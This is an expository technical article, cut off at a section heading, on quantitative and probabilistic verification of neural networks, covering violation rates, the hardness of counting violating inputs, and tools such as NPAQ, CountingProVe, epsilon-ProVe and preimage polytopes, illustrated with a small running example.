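# Quantitative and Probabilistic Specifications for Neural Networks

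## What a quantitative property asks that a worst-case property does not

A quantitative specification for a neural network limits how often the network may break a requirement. The more common worst-case specification requires an acceptable output for every input in some set, so a single bad input violates it. Most work in formal verification of neural networks, which aims to prove mathematically how a network behaves, has used worst-case specifications. From about 2018, several groups began trying to determine the share of inputs for which a network breaks the requirement, or the probability of a breach when inputs follow a stated distribution.

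### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, each of them a list of numbers. Layer 1 holds the input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for every later layer i as

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i)

Here W_i is a matrix of weights and B_i a list of biases, both set by training, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) acts on each entry separately. Many networks have no ReLU on the last layer. If we know which ReLU nodes output zero and which are positive, the rest is linear algebra. But n such nodes allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and Katz and colleagues proved that deciding even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete.

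One network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a single ReLU node whose output is

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

Outputs above 0.3 count as violations. The inputs that produce them are exactly those with x₁ + x₂ > 1.8, which form a triangle at the corner (1, 1) of the unit square. Its two short sides have length 0.2, so its area is 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

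A property consists of a precondition that selects the inputs of interest and a postcondition on the output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the worst-case version in its usual form, that the condition ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in the set X. Verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X where ψ fails. "SAT" means that the search found one, so the network violates the property, and "UNSAT" means that none exists, so the property holds. The result for the running example is SAT, with the point (1, 1), where y = 0.5, as a valid counterexample.

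Local robustness is the property researchers study most, and its precondition is a norm ball. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. This norm is the largest difference between x and x′ in any one coordinate, so the "ball" is a box. In the example, the ball of radius 0.4 around the centre of the square contains no point with x₁ + x₂ above 1.8, and the requirement y ≤ 0.3 holds throughout. At radius 0.45 the ball reaches (0.95, 0.95), where y = 0.4, so the requirement fails.

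*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines a verification method as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it reaches one or the other in finite time for any network. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, carries limits on the inputs through the network step by step. In the example, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, subtracting 1.5 gives −1.5 to 0.5, and the ReLU leaves 0 to 0.5. The method is sound because these limits are all correct, but it is incomplete because 0.3 lies inside the final range and the method therefore can't conclude anything.

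Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the input set into pieces and bounding each piece again. Halving both input ranges settles three of the four quarters immediately, because the sum there cannot exceed 1.5 and the output is 0. The search then keeps halving the last quarter. After four halvings of each input, the box where both inputs are between 0.9375 and 1 has a guaranteed output of at least 0.375, so every point in it is a counterexample and the search ends.

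In practice, verifiers can offer less than the definitions suggest. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, runs on floating-point arithmetic, and they acknowledge that their corrections for rounding error do not guarantee soundness. A complete method can still time out, because a finite running time may be days. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on the field's annual contest, in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

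ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 small ReLU networks to turn five measurements of a nearby aircraft's position and speed into scores for five steering advisories. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in 2017. Those properties became a standard benchmark, and VNN-COMP 2025 still included them.

One of the ten properties, φ2, shows why people became dissatisfied with yes-or-no answers. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when an intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of the networks. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. "Violated" was the correct answer for all 35, but it did not show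 whether the violations covered a tiny part of the input range or most of it.

### Rates, probabilities and tolerances

The violation rate is the size of the violating set divided by the size of the whole input set, where size may be a count or a volume. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines it by counting, after rounding inputs to a fixed number of decimal digits. At two decimals the unit square holds 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. In the running example 210 of them violate the requirement, a rate of 2.06%, and finer grids bring this down towards the exact area of 2%. The paper's own two-input example network violates its requirement at 8,951 of the same 10,201 points, or 87.7%, yet a standard verifier returns SAT for both networks.

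The violation probability replaces the set with an input distribution. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, build it from a network, a property function s(x) that is zero or more when the input violates the property, and an input model p(x), meaning a probability density over inputs. The violation probability is then the integral

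I = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

where the bracket equals 1 for violating inputs and 0 for the rest. In the example one can take s(x) = y − 0.3. (This adds the boundary line x₁ + x₂ = 1.8 to the violations, but a line has no area.) If p is uniform over the square, the integral is the area of the corner, 0.02, and the probability equals the rate. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, make the same link for networks with n binary inputs: the count of satisfying inputs divided by 2ⁿ is a probability, on the implicit assumption that all inputs are equally likely. Under another distribution the same corner could weigh far more or far less than 2%.

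A distribution also lets a property cover unbounded inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers inputs with Gaussian noise, which has no largest possible value. Methods that bound the output over a bounded input set are poorly suited to such noise. The probability that the output stays within its safety limits is still well defined, and the paper computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on it.

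Neither a rate nor a probability is yet a specification, because nobody can pass or fail a number. For that one needs a tolerance p, and the requirement becomes

P(violation) ≤ p

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, require that for two random inputs that lie close together, the outputs also lie close together with probability at least 1 − ε, so ε is the tolerated violation probability. Every property of this type requires choosing which inputs count and with what weight, what makes an output a violation, and how much violation to accept. A worst-case property also needs a set of inputs and a violation test, but it fails if even one input in the set produces a violation.

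| Requirement on the running example | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No input in the square gives y > 0.3 | Fails; (1, 1) is a counterexample |
| P(y > 0.3) ≤ 5%, uniform inputs | Holds; the probability is 2% |
| P(y > 0.3) ≤ 1%, uniform inputs | Fails |

The worst-case property is the strictest. If a set contains no violating input, the violation probability is zero under every distribution on that set, so the network meets any tolerance. The reverse does not hold, as the second row shows.

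Some probabilistic properties have no worst-case counterpart over single inputs. Boetius and colleagues allow a requirement to combine several probabilities. Their leading example is demographic parity, a fairness condition on a network that makes yes-or-no decisions about people. It requires the probability of a "yes" for a disadvantaged person, divided by the probability of a "yes" for an advantaged person, to be at least γ, commonly 0.8. This property is defined only for a distribution over people, so no individual applicant can be a counterexample.

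### Probability zero still leaves room for a counterexample

For continuous inputs, the worst-case property is not quite the special case p = 0. Webb and colleagues treat it as such when they write that an integral of exactly zero corresponds to the classical notion of a formally verifiable network.

Suppose the rule in the running example is changed so that outputs of 0.5 or more are violations. The output reaches 0.5 only where x₁ + x₂ = 2, which happens inside the square only at the point (1, 1). A point has no area, so the violation probability under uniform inputs is zero, but a worst-case verifier would still correctly return SAT. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) states that the probability is 0 if the distribution can produce no adversarial example, which is an input that a small perturbation has pushed into the wrong class. However, a probability of 0 does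 not imply that no such example exists.

The difference between zero probability of violation and no violations hardly matters for the original rule, y > 0.3. Because the network is continuous and the inequality is strict, any violating point has a small region of violating points around it, and a uniform distribution gives that region positive probability. The difference can matter when the violation test includes its boundary, as the test s(x) ≥ 0 of Webb and colleagues does, or when the distribution gives no weight to part of the set. It disappears on the binary inputs of Baluta and colleagues, since each input has probability 1/2ⁿ.

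### Violation probability and confidence

A violation probability is a property of a network and an input distribution. Papers often conflate it with confidence, which is a property of the procedure used to estimate that probability.

Suppose someone who does not know the area of the corner draws 1,000 uniform inputs and counts violations. The true violation probability is 2%, so they will find 20 on average, but one run may find 15 and the next 26, giving estimates of 1.5% and 2.6%. A report based on such sampling should therefore include both a bound and a confidence level, for example "the violation probability is below 3%, with 99% confidence". Confidence is the long-run share of runs in which the procedure's statement is correct. Raising it to 99.9% requires more samples or a looser bound, and does not make the network safer.

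Baluta and colleagues define the figures separately. Their procedure returns a count within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the answer for the running example would fall between 1.82% and 2.2% in at least 95% of runs. Boetius and colleagues call methods of this kind "probably sound", meaning that their proofs are valid only with a probability fixed in advance. Bounds proved without random sampling need no confidence figure.

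Inconsistent notation makes the confusion worse. Mangal and colleagues use ε for the tolerated violation probability, Baluta and colleagues use it for the relative error of the estimate, and other papers often use it for the radius of a norm ball. Katz and colleagues use δ for that radius.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest example of blurred wording, because it uses "confidence" for a bound on a probability. It reports certifying larger perturbations than worst-case analysis does "with at least a 99.99% confidence". For one small digit classifier, averaged over ten test images, the certified radius rises from 0.02722 in the worst case to 0.04394, a gain of 61.4%. The 99.99%, written γ_L, is a proven lower bound on the probability that the classifier's original class still outscores a given rival class when random noise perturbs the image. In the terms used here,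 the violation probability is at most 0.01%. This is not the chance that the certified radius is wrong. A confidence level describes repeated runs of a sampling procedure, and the derivation involves no sampling. The larger radius may still include a small share of bad perturbations, so it is a weaker guarantee than a worst-case radius, even when the bound is close to 100%.

### What people want the number for

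Ranking networks is the clearest example of what a yes-or-no verifier cannot do. Marzari and colleagues point out that once two networks have each failed on at least one input, a SAT result gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose we compare the running example with a second network whose bias is −1.6 instead of −1.5. The second network's violating corner has sides of 0.1 and an area of 0.005. The verifier labels both networks "unsafe", although the violation rate is 2% for the first and 0.5% for the second.

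Baluta and colleagues counted adversarial inputs for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, before and after applying two defences based on adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs). By this count, the defended networks were less robust than the undefended ones. A test for whether any adversarial inputs exist could not have shown this if, as one would expect, both versions had some.

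An estimate can rank networks only if it is precise enough, though. Marzari and colleagues computed intervals for the violation rate of φ2 on five ACAS Xu networks, at a stated confidence of at least 99%. The lowest interval runs from 0.74% to 3.43% and the highest from 2.35% to 5.22%. All five contain the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so they do not establish that any of the networks is safer than another. On two randomly generated test networks with five inputs, the same method gave intervals of 8.42% to 13.2% and 48.59% to 52.22%, so the second network almost certainly has the higher violation rate. Exact counts would settle the close cases, but computing them is even harder than deciding whether a violation exists.

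Marzari and colleagues also suggest guiding training by using the count as a quantity to reduce. In the running example, moving the bias from −1.5 to −1.6 to −1.7 lowers the violation rate from 2% to 0.5% to 0. The worst-case answer stays "unsafe" until the third value, so a trainer who sees only that answer cannot tell that the first step helped. A method that also lists the violating inputs lets developers add them to the training data and build a shield that blocks the unsafe actions while the network is running.

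The remaining reason is risk. Webb and colleagues consider a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to be perfectly robust, and a network large enough to be useful is probably too large to verify fully, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. They argue that it is enough to show that the violation probability is below an acceptable level. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, takes the same view of systems that face ordinary noise and no attacker, though whether any tolerance is acceptable depends on who chooses the inputs and how serious a failure would be. Marzari and colleagues treat the violation rate as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action. This is correct only if the inputs in use are spread evenly over the set, and there is no obvious reason to expect that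 of encounters between aircraft.

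## Counting the inputs that violate a property

A suspected violation is easy to check by running the network on the input and looking at the output. Problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find, make up the class NP. The corresponding problems of counting solutions make up the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). The standard example uses a Boolean formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is a list of clauses, such as (a or b) and (not a or c), that must all be true. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete, meaning that it is in #P and every other problem in #P reduces to it.

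Counting a formula's solutions also shows whether it has any, but counting can be far harder than finding one, even when finding one is easy. For example, making either bracket true satisfies the formula (a and b) or (c and not d). The assignments that fail it are exactly the solutions of the CNF formula (not a or not b) and (not c or d), so counting solutions for formulas of the first shape is as hard as counting them for CNF. Baluta and colleagues also cite Seinosuke Toda's 1989 theorem that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a single #P count could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP.

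Approximating the count is still hard if the error must be small relative to the count. An estimate within 10% of the true count is 0 exactly when the true count is 0, so computing one would also solve SAT. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no efficient randomized method, including Monte Carlo sampling, can guarantee a small relative error for every network unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve efficiently with one-sided error. Few complexity theorists expect the two to be equal. A small absolute error is much easier to guarantee. Testing about 26,500 random inputs is enough to estimate any network's violation rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. The methods below are therefore worth the extra computation mainly when a percentage point is too coarse, when the answer has to be certain, or when someone needs to know where the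 violations are.

### Turning formulas into networks

The proof that counting violations is #P-hard translates an arbitrary CNF formula into a network and a property, so that the network has exactly as many violating inputs as the formula has solutions.

Baluta and colleagues do this with binarized neurons, whose inputs and weights are +1 or −1. An input of +1 stands for true. Each clause becomes one neuron. A true literal (a variable or its negation) adds 1 to the neuron's sum and a false one subtracts 1, so the sum for a clause with m literals is −m only when all of them are false. The neuron outputs +1 for any larger sum. A final neuron adds the outputs of the n clause neurons and outputs +1 only if the total is n.

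For (a or b) and (not a or c), the two clause neurons output the signs of a + b + 1 and −a + c + 1. Four of the eight possible inputs satisfy the formula, and the same four make the network fire. The printed proof needs a strict threshold, because its current one lets a clause neuron fire even at the minimum sum, which would make every clause true. It also needs one shared input per variable. It gives each occurrence of a variable its own input, so the example would have four inputs instead of three, and 9 of 16 combinations would pass instead of 4 of 8. With these two small repairs, the argument works.

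Marzari and colleagues obtain their result for ReLU networks from the construction with which Katz and colleagues had proved NP-completeness. The inputs are 0 or 1, negation is 1 − x, and a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

A clause outputs 0 if all three of its literals are 0, and 1 otherwise. The n clause outputs sum to n exactly when the formula is true, so solutions and violating inputs match one to one. The match depends on restricting inputs to 0 and 1, because a clause with literals (½, ½, 0) would also output 1. This restriction does not weaken the hardness proof, since 0 and 1 form a very coarse grid. Discretization also puts the problem in #P, and so makes it #P-complete, because a finite grid has finitely many violating points and one run of the network checks each of them.

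### NPAQ: from network to formula

Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, converts a binarized network and a property into a CNF formula, then runs existing counting software on the formula.

The first step reduces each binarized neuron to a threshold on how many of its inputs are on. The original neuron adds up its inputs, rescales the sum with constants fixed by training, and outputs the sign. Baluta and colleagues give the example of a neuron with three weights of +1 and a bias of −2, which reduces to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, where each x is now 0 or 1.

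The second step encodes each threshold as clauses using a sorting circuit. The circuit puts the input bits that are 1 first, so at least c inputs are 1 exactly when the c-th sorted bit is 1. Each gate becomes a few clauses and adds new variables for its outputs, which can change the number of solutions. For x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, the circuit has two output bits and the clauses leave the first free, so the formula has two solutions where the threshold has one.

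NPAQ counts only the distinct settings of the original variables. Baluta and colleagues call an encoding equi-witnessable if every solution of the original formula extends to a solution of the encoding, and every solution of the encoding, restricted to the original variables, solves the original formula. Under these two conditions, NPAQ's count equals the number of solutions of the original formula. They also prove that joining equi-witnessable encodings with "and" produces another equi-witnessable encoding, so NPAQ can encode each neuron and the requirement separately. The size of the final formula grows linearly with the size of the network.

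The third step is approximate counting, done by a program called ApproxMC3. The program adds random parity constraints to the formula, each requiring a random set of variables to contain an even (or odd) number of ones. Each constraint eliminates about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain, a SAT solver lists them, and the program doubles their number once for each constraint to estimate the original total. If 37 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2²⁰, or about 38.8 million. Repeating this with new random constraints and taking the median makes a badly wrong answer unlikely.

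For a true count N and a reported count r, the guarantee is

Pr[N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N] ≥ 1 − δ

The translation into a formula is exact, so the uncertainty comes only from the random constraints. Unlike plain sampling, the method keeps its relative accuracy however rare the violations are. But the guarantee is probabilistic, and the experiments used loose settings. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a count may be off by a factor of up to 1.8 in either direction, and in up to one run in five it may fall outside that range. In a test on three formulas, runs with ε = 0.1 took about 16 times as long.

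Baluta and colleagues ran NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. The networks and the properties tested on them produced 1,056 formulas, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. Encoding a network took at most a minute, and counting took nearly all the remaining time. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 involved the deepest of the four network designs.

### What NPAQ measured

The robustness experiment used handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. For each of 30 test images, NPAQ counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels made the network misclassify the image. With up to two flips, between 10% and 16% of the altered images were adversarial, depending on the network design. With exactly five flips, the share was between 22% and 39%. The most accurate design had the highest share at five flips, but NPAQ timed out on 17 of its 30 images, so that share is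 an average over only 13.

Approximate counting was not really necessary. A 100-pixel image has 5,051 variants within two pixel flips and about 75 million with exactly five, and a network this small can process all of them. The approximation matters for the finding that adversarial training made the networks less robust. Defended networks had more adversarial inputs within two flips in 11 of 16 comparisons. The largest of these gaps was a factor of 1.86, between average counts of 518 and 961, but two estimates of the same count can differ by a factor of 3.24 and both still satisfy the guarantee. The ranking may well be right, and running the networks on all 5,051 variants of each image would have shown whether it is.

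The networks in the fairness experiment predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from 66 binary features, which allow too many possible inputs to enumerate. By NPAQ's count, changing only a person's recorded marital status, gender or race changed the prediction for about 19% of all possible inputs on average. The direction of the bias depended on the network. In one, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.13% of inputs and lowered it for 2.07%, while in another it raised the prediction for 5.84% and lowered it for 10.19%.

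These figures also provide a check on NPAQ's accuracy, because for each change the shares of inputs whose prediction rises, falls or stays the same should add up to 100%. Across the 12 combinations of network and feature, the published shares add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%. The errors therefore seem to be a few percent, far smaller than the factor of 1.8 that the guarantee allows.

The last experiment tested trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to output a chosen label whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. Researchers usually measure success on test images with the trigger added, whereas NPAQ counted successes over all 2⁹⁶ possible images that contain the trigger. One network gave the attacker's label for 77.7% of the test images but for only 0.19% of all possible images. Baluta and colleagues also compared three training snapshots for each of 20 attacks, and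 the same snapshot was the most successful by both measures in only 10 cases. But almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like static, and a count gives each the same weight as a legible digit, so the test-set figure would be more useful to an attacker who adds the trigger to real digits.

### Exact counts from a yes-or-no verifier

NPAQ handles only binarized networks. Converting an ordinary network to a binarized one generally changes which inputs violate a property, so a count for the converted network does not apply to the original.

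Marzari and colleagues use an ordinary verifier to count violations in general networks. For each box of inputs, their algorithm runs the verifier twice, once to look for a violating input and once to look for an acceptable one. A box with no violating inputs adds nothing to the total, and a box with no acceptable inputs adds its full size. If a box has both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. The final total gives the violation rate.

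Their two-input example network must output at least 0. The input (1, 0) gives −5, but some other inputs give acceptable outputs, so the algorithm begins by splitting the input square into boxes. Once every box contains only violating inputs or only acceptable ones, the violating boxes contain 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points.

The result is certain if the verifier is sound and complete, but an incomplete verifier can make the count too high. The algorithm can also need a very large number of boxes. In the running example, the 210 violating grid points form a staircase with 20 steps. A box that contained the innermost points of two steps would also contain an acceptable point, so the algorithm needs at least 20 violating boxes. On a grid with three decimals, it needs at least 200. In five dimensions, each extra decimal multiplies the number of grid points along a slanted boundary of this kind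 by about 10,000, and every box requires two calls to a verifier that solves an NP-complete problem.

Exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes. It did not finish within 24 hours on any of the networks with five or ten inputs, or on the ACAS Xu networks. Exact counts are still useful as a reference on small networks. When inputs are uniformly distributed, the probabilistic robustness is one minus the violation rate, as *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) states explicitly, so an exact count can reveal errors in a sampling method.

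### CountingProVe's lower bound

For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues propose CountingProVe, which counts exactly in one small, randomly chosen part of the input set and scales the answer up. A single run works as follows:

1. Sample inputs from the current box and keep the ones that violate the property.
2. Cut the box along one input at the median of these points, so that each side has about half of the violations.
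3. Flip a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, when the box is small enough, run the exact count on it.

The estimate from the run is

VR = 2^(s−β) · VR_leaf · α₁ · α₂ · … · α_s

VR_leaf is the violation rate in the final box, and α_i is the share of the box that the i-th cut kept. Multiplying these gives the violations in the final box as a share of the original input set. Since each cut removed about half of the violations, the factor 2^s restores the total. β is a small safety margin. CountingProVe runs t times and reports the lowest estimate.

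In the running example with β = 0, the violating corner has an area of 0.02, and the median of its points along x₁ is about 0.941. A single cut there leaves violations of area 0.01 on each side, so doubling gives the correct 0.02 whichever side the coin flip selects. A cut at x₁ = 0.9 instead leaves 0.005 on the left and 0.015 on the right, so the estimate is either 0.01 or 0.03, which still average to 0.02.

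Before the margin is applied, the estimate is correct on average for any choice of cuts, because a given violating point survives s coin flips with probability 2^(−s) and the factor 2^s cancels this. With the margin included, the expected estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its mean by a given factor, so the chance of an overestimate in one run is at most 2^(−β). The lowest of t estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt). Poor cuts can loosen the bound, but this limit on the failure probability still holds. Marzari and colleagues set β = 0.02 and t = 350, for a failure probability of at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%.

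Running CountingProVe on the negated property gives a lower bound on the share of acceptable inputs, and subtracting this bound from 100% gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Each end of the interval holds with 99.2% confidence, and both hold together with about 98.4% confidence, slightly less than the 99% that the paper reports for its intervals.

Settings that give a narrower interval take longer to run. On a two-input network with a true rate of 55.22%, 350 runs with β = 0.02 took 34 minutes and gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5%. Five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and gave an interval from 19.39% to 84.35% at the same stated confidence.

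CountingProVe produced intervals for 34 networks on the ACAS Xu property φ2. The intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average, and each took about four hours to compute. Marzari and colleagues also tried five networks on φ3, which holds for all of the ACAS Xu networks. The true violation rate is therefore 0, but the upper limits were between 2.26% and 2.88%.

The safety margin accounts for about half of that. Even if a network has no violations and every cut is perfectly balanced, the estimated share of acceptable inputs is 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%, which leaves an upper limit of 1.4% on the share of violations. Lowering this limit to 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 4,850 runs instead of 350, so CountingProVe is a poor tool for the small tolerances that safety requirements usually involve.

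### Boxes that are probably safe

A violation rate does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore poses the problem of listing all the safe regions. This problem is also #P-hard, since a complete list yields the count. The paper's approximate method, ε-ProVe, splits boxes as the exact count does but tests them with random samples instead of a verifier. It labels a box safe if all n sampled inputs satisfy the property and unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it cuts the box in half. It leaves out of the safe set any box below a minimum size, which depends on the parameter ε.

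Bound propagation computes an output range that is too wide, so it errs towards caution. The range of sampled outputs in ε-ProVe is too narrow, and a box labelled safe may contain violations. A 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits bounds how many. If less than a fraction R of the box were acceptable, the chance that n random inputs would all pass is below Rⁿ. When they do all pass, one can therefore state with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R is acceptable. For this to hold in m boxes at once with total confidence α, the number of samples per box must satisfy

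n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m))

With R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and 10,000 boxes, n is about 3,200. The experiments used 3,500. "Safe" here means that violations of the requirement probably fill at most 0.5% of the box. A box in which one input in 10,000 is a violation would pass about 70% of the time.

A theorem in the paper also guarantees that the boxes cover a minimum share of the true safe set, but this guarantee has little practical use. The share is ((k − 2)/k)^d, where d is the number of inputs and k measures how coarse the safe set is compared with the smallest box. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs and under 1% with 22. The theorem also assumes that R exceeds 1 minus the volume of the smallest box. The experiments allowed 18 halvings, so that volume is about 0.000004 of the input set, and R = 99.5% is too low. The guarantee on violations inside each box does not depend on this assumption.

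The measured coverage was still close to the safe rate. On a two-input network, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the input space. The exact count took 234 minutes and gave a safe rate of 79.1%. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe's boxes covered 64.72% of the input space in about a minute, and a million random samples gave an estimated safe rate of 67.59%.

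Four methods have produced results, or failed to, for property φ2 on the ACAS Xu network numbered 2.1:

| Method | Violation rate | Time | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | None | Stopped after 24 hours | Certain, had it finished |
| CountingProVe | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 minutes | Probable |
| ε-ProVe | At most about 3.0% | 26.9 seconds | Probable |
| One million random samples | 0.75% | 0.6 seconds | Probable |

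The figure for ε-ProVe adds the 2.53% of inputs outside its safe boxes to the 0.5% that may be violations inside them. The times come from two different computers, but they differ by too much for that to matter. Plain sampling gives by far the most precise rate here, with 99% limits about 0.02 percentage points either side of the estimate. ε-ProVe also provides a map of 2,462 boxes. CountingProVe gives an imprecise rate and no map, and branch-and-bound methods have since produced proven bounds on the same benchmark much faster.

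A map with thousands of boxes is hard to use, and ε-ProVe can run out of memory on difficult problems. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego et al., 2025) attributes this to ε-ProVe's reliance on a single decision tree. The paper's successor method, RF-ProVe, trains many randomized decision trees on labelled samples, and each tree divides the input set differently. Leaves that contain only samples with the desired output become candidate boxes. RF-ProVe then tests candidates with too few samples on ln δ / ln R fresh samples, all of which must give the desired output. For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, that is about 1,380 samples per box.

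In experiments, RF-ProVe needed fewer regions than earlier methods. Its regions are boxes that can overlap, so their volumes no longer add up to the volume of the whole set, and RF-ProVe estimates total coverage by sampling.

### Polytopes that are certainly safe

A region can also come with a proof. The set of inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs is the preimage of those outputs. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, fill as much of the preimage as they can with polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides. They use the result to check a quantitative property (I, O, p). For an input set I, a set O of acceptable outputs and a proportion p, the property holds if

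vol(f_I⁻¹(O)) / vol(I) ≥ p

where f_I⁻¹(O) is the part of I that the network f maps into O. In other words, the violation rate may be at most 1 − p.

The polytopes come from bound propagation that uses linear bounds instead of constant ones. Suppose the input z of a ReLU node lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The node's output lies between the lines αz and u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1. Propagating these bounds through the network gives a linear function that never exceeds the true safety margin. The network is guaranteed to satisfy the requirement wherever this function is at least 0.

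In the running example, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. The upper line gives y ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂), so the requirement y ≤ 0.3 must hold wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2. This polytope covers 68% of the square, but the requirement actually holds on 98% of it.

To close the gap, the algorithm splits the region and bounds each part again. It can split on an input or along the surface where a ReLU node switches on. The example has a single node, so splitting at z = 0 removes the approximation. Where z ≤ 0, the output is 0 and every input is safe. Where z > 0, y = z and the inputs are safe up to x₁ + x₂ = 1.8. The two safe polytopes together cover exactly 98% of the region, which proves the property for p = 0.95. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, so enough of these splits will settle any quantitative property, though the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of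 nodes.

Zhang and colleagues use random samples to decide which region to split next and to choose the values of α. Sampling errors can slow the algorithm but cannot make a polytope wrong. When the volume estimated from the samples reaches the target p, the algorithm computes the exact volume of the polytopes and answers "true" only if that volume also reaches p. The guarantee therefore needs no confidence level.

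The two certified cases are small. In the first, a network assigns points on a two-dimensional map to one of four parking lots. In just under a second, the algorithm built two polytopes covering 95.2% of one lot, which proved that the network labels at least 95% of it correctly. The second is VCAS, a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with four inputs, one of them held fixed. In 5.6 seconds, the algorithm built six polytopes covering 90.8% of the input set, which proved that the 90% target was met.

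Computing the preimage exactly takes much longer. On nine VCAS networks, the exact computation needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds on average, while the approximation needed 12 polytopes and 11 seconds to cover about 91% of the preimage. A later version of the framework, *PREMAP* (2024), also produces over-approximations, which contain the whole preimage plus some other inputs. On the parking task, their volume exceeded the true volume by 6% to 10%, and computing them took about a second. An over-approximation gives an upper bound on the share of safe inputs, so it can refute a quantitative property but cannot prove one.

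Zhang and colleagues also tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 nodes. When noise could change each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, by up to 0.08, 522 polytopes covered 75.1% of the perturbed images after 306 seconds. At 0.09, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5%. At 0.04, the leading worst-case verifier, α,β-CROWN, returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while two polytopes covered all the sampled images within about 3 seconds. Covering every sample does not prove the worst-case property, because the samples could have missed a small uncovered region.

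*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Its tool, PREMAP2, computes tighter bounds and chooses its cuts more carefully. It is at least ten times faster than its predecessor on control tasks. On patch attacks, where an attacker may change every pixel in one small area of an image, it finishes about three times as many non-trivial cases within the time limit. It also accepts non-uniform input distributions.

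Björklund and colleagues describe their quantitative guarantees as exact and not statistical, which is true of membership, since every input inside one of the polytopes satisfies the requirement. The percentage of the input set that the polytopes cover is a statistical estimate, because PREMAP2 estimates their volumes by sampling and can attach confidence intervals to them.

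## Proving upper and lower bounds on the probability of violation

Proving a bound on a violation probability requires a region of inputs on which the network's behaviour is certain, and the exact probability of that region under the input distribution. Bound propagation establishes the network's behaviour on the region. The need for an exact probability restricts the region's shape, because probabilities are easy to compute for boxes but hard for most other shapes in many dimensions.

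### One linear bound and Hoeffding's inequality

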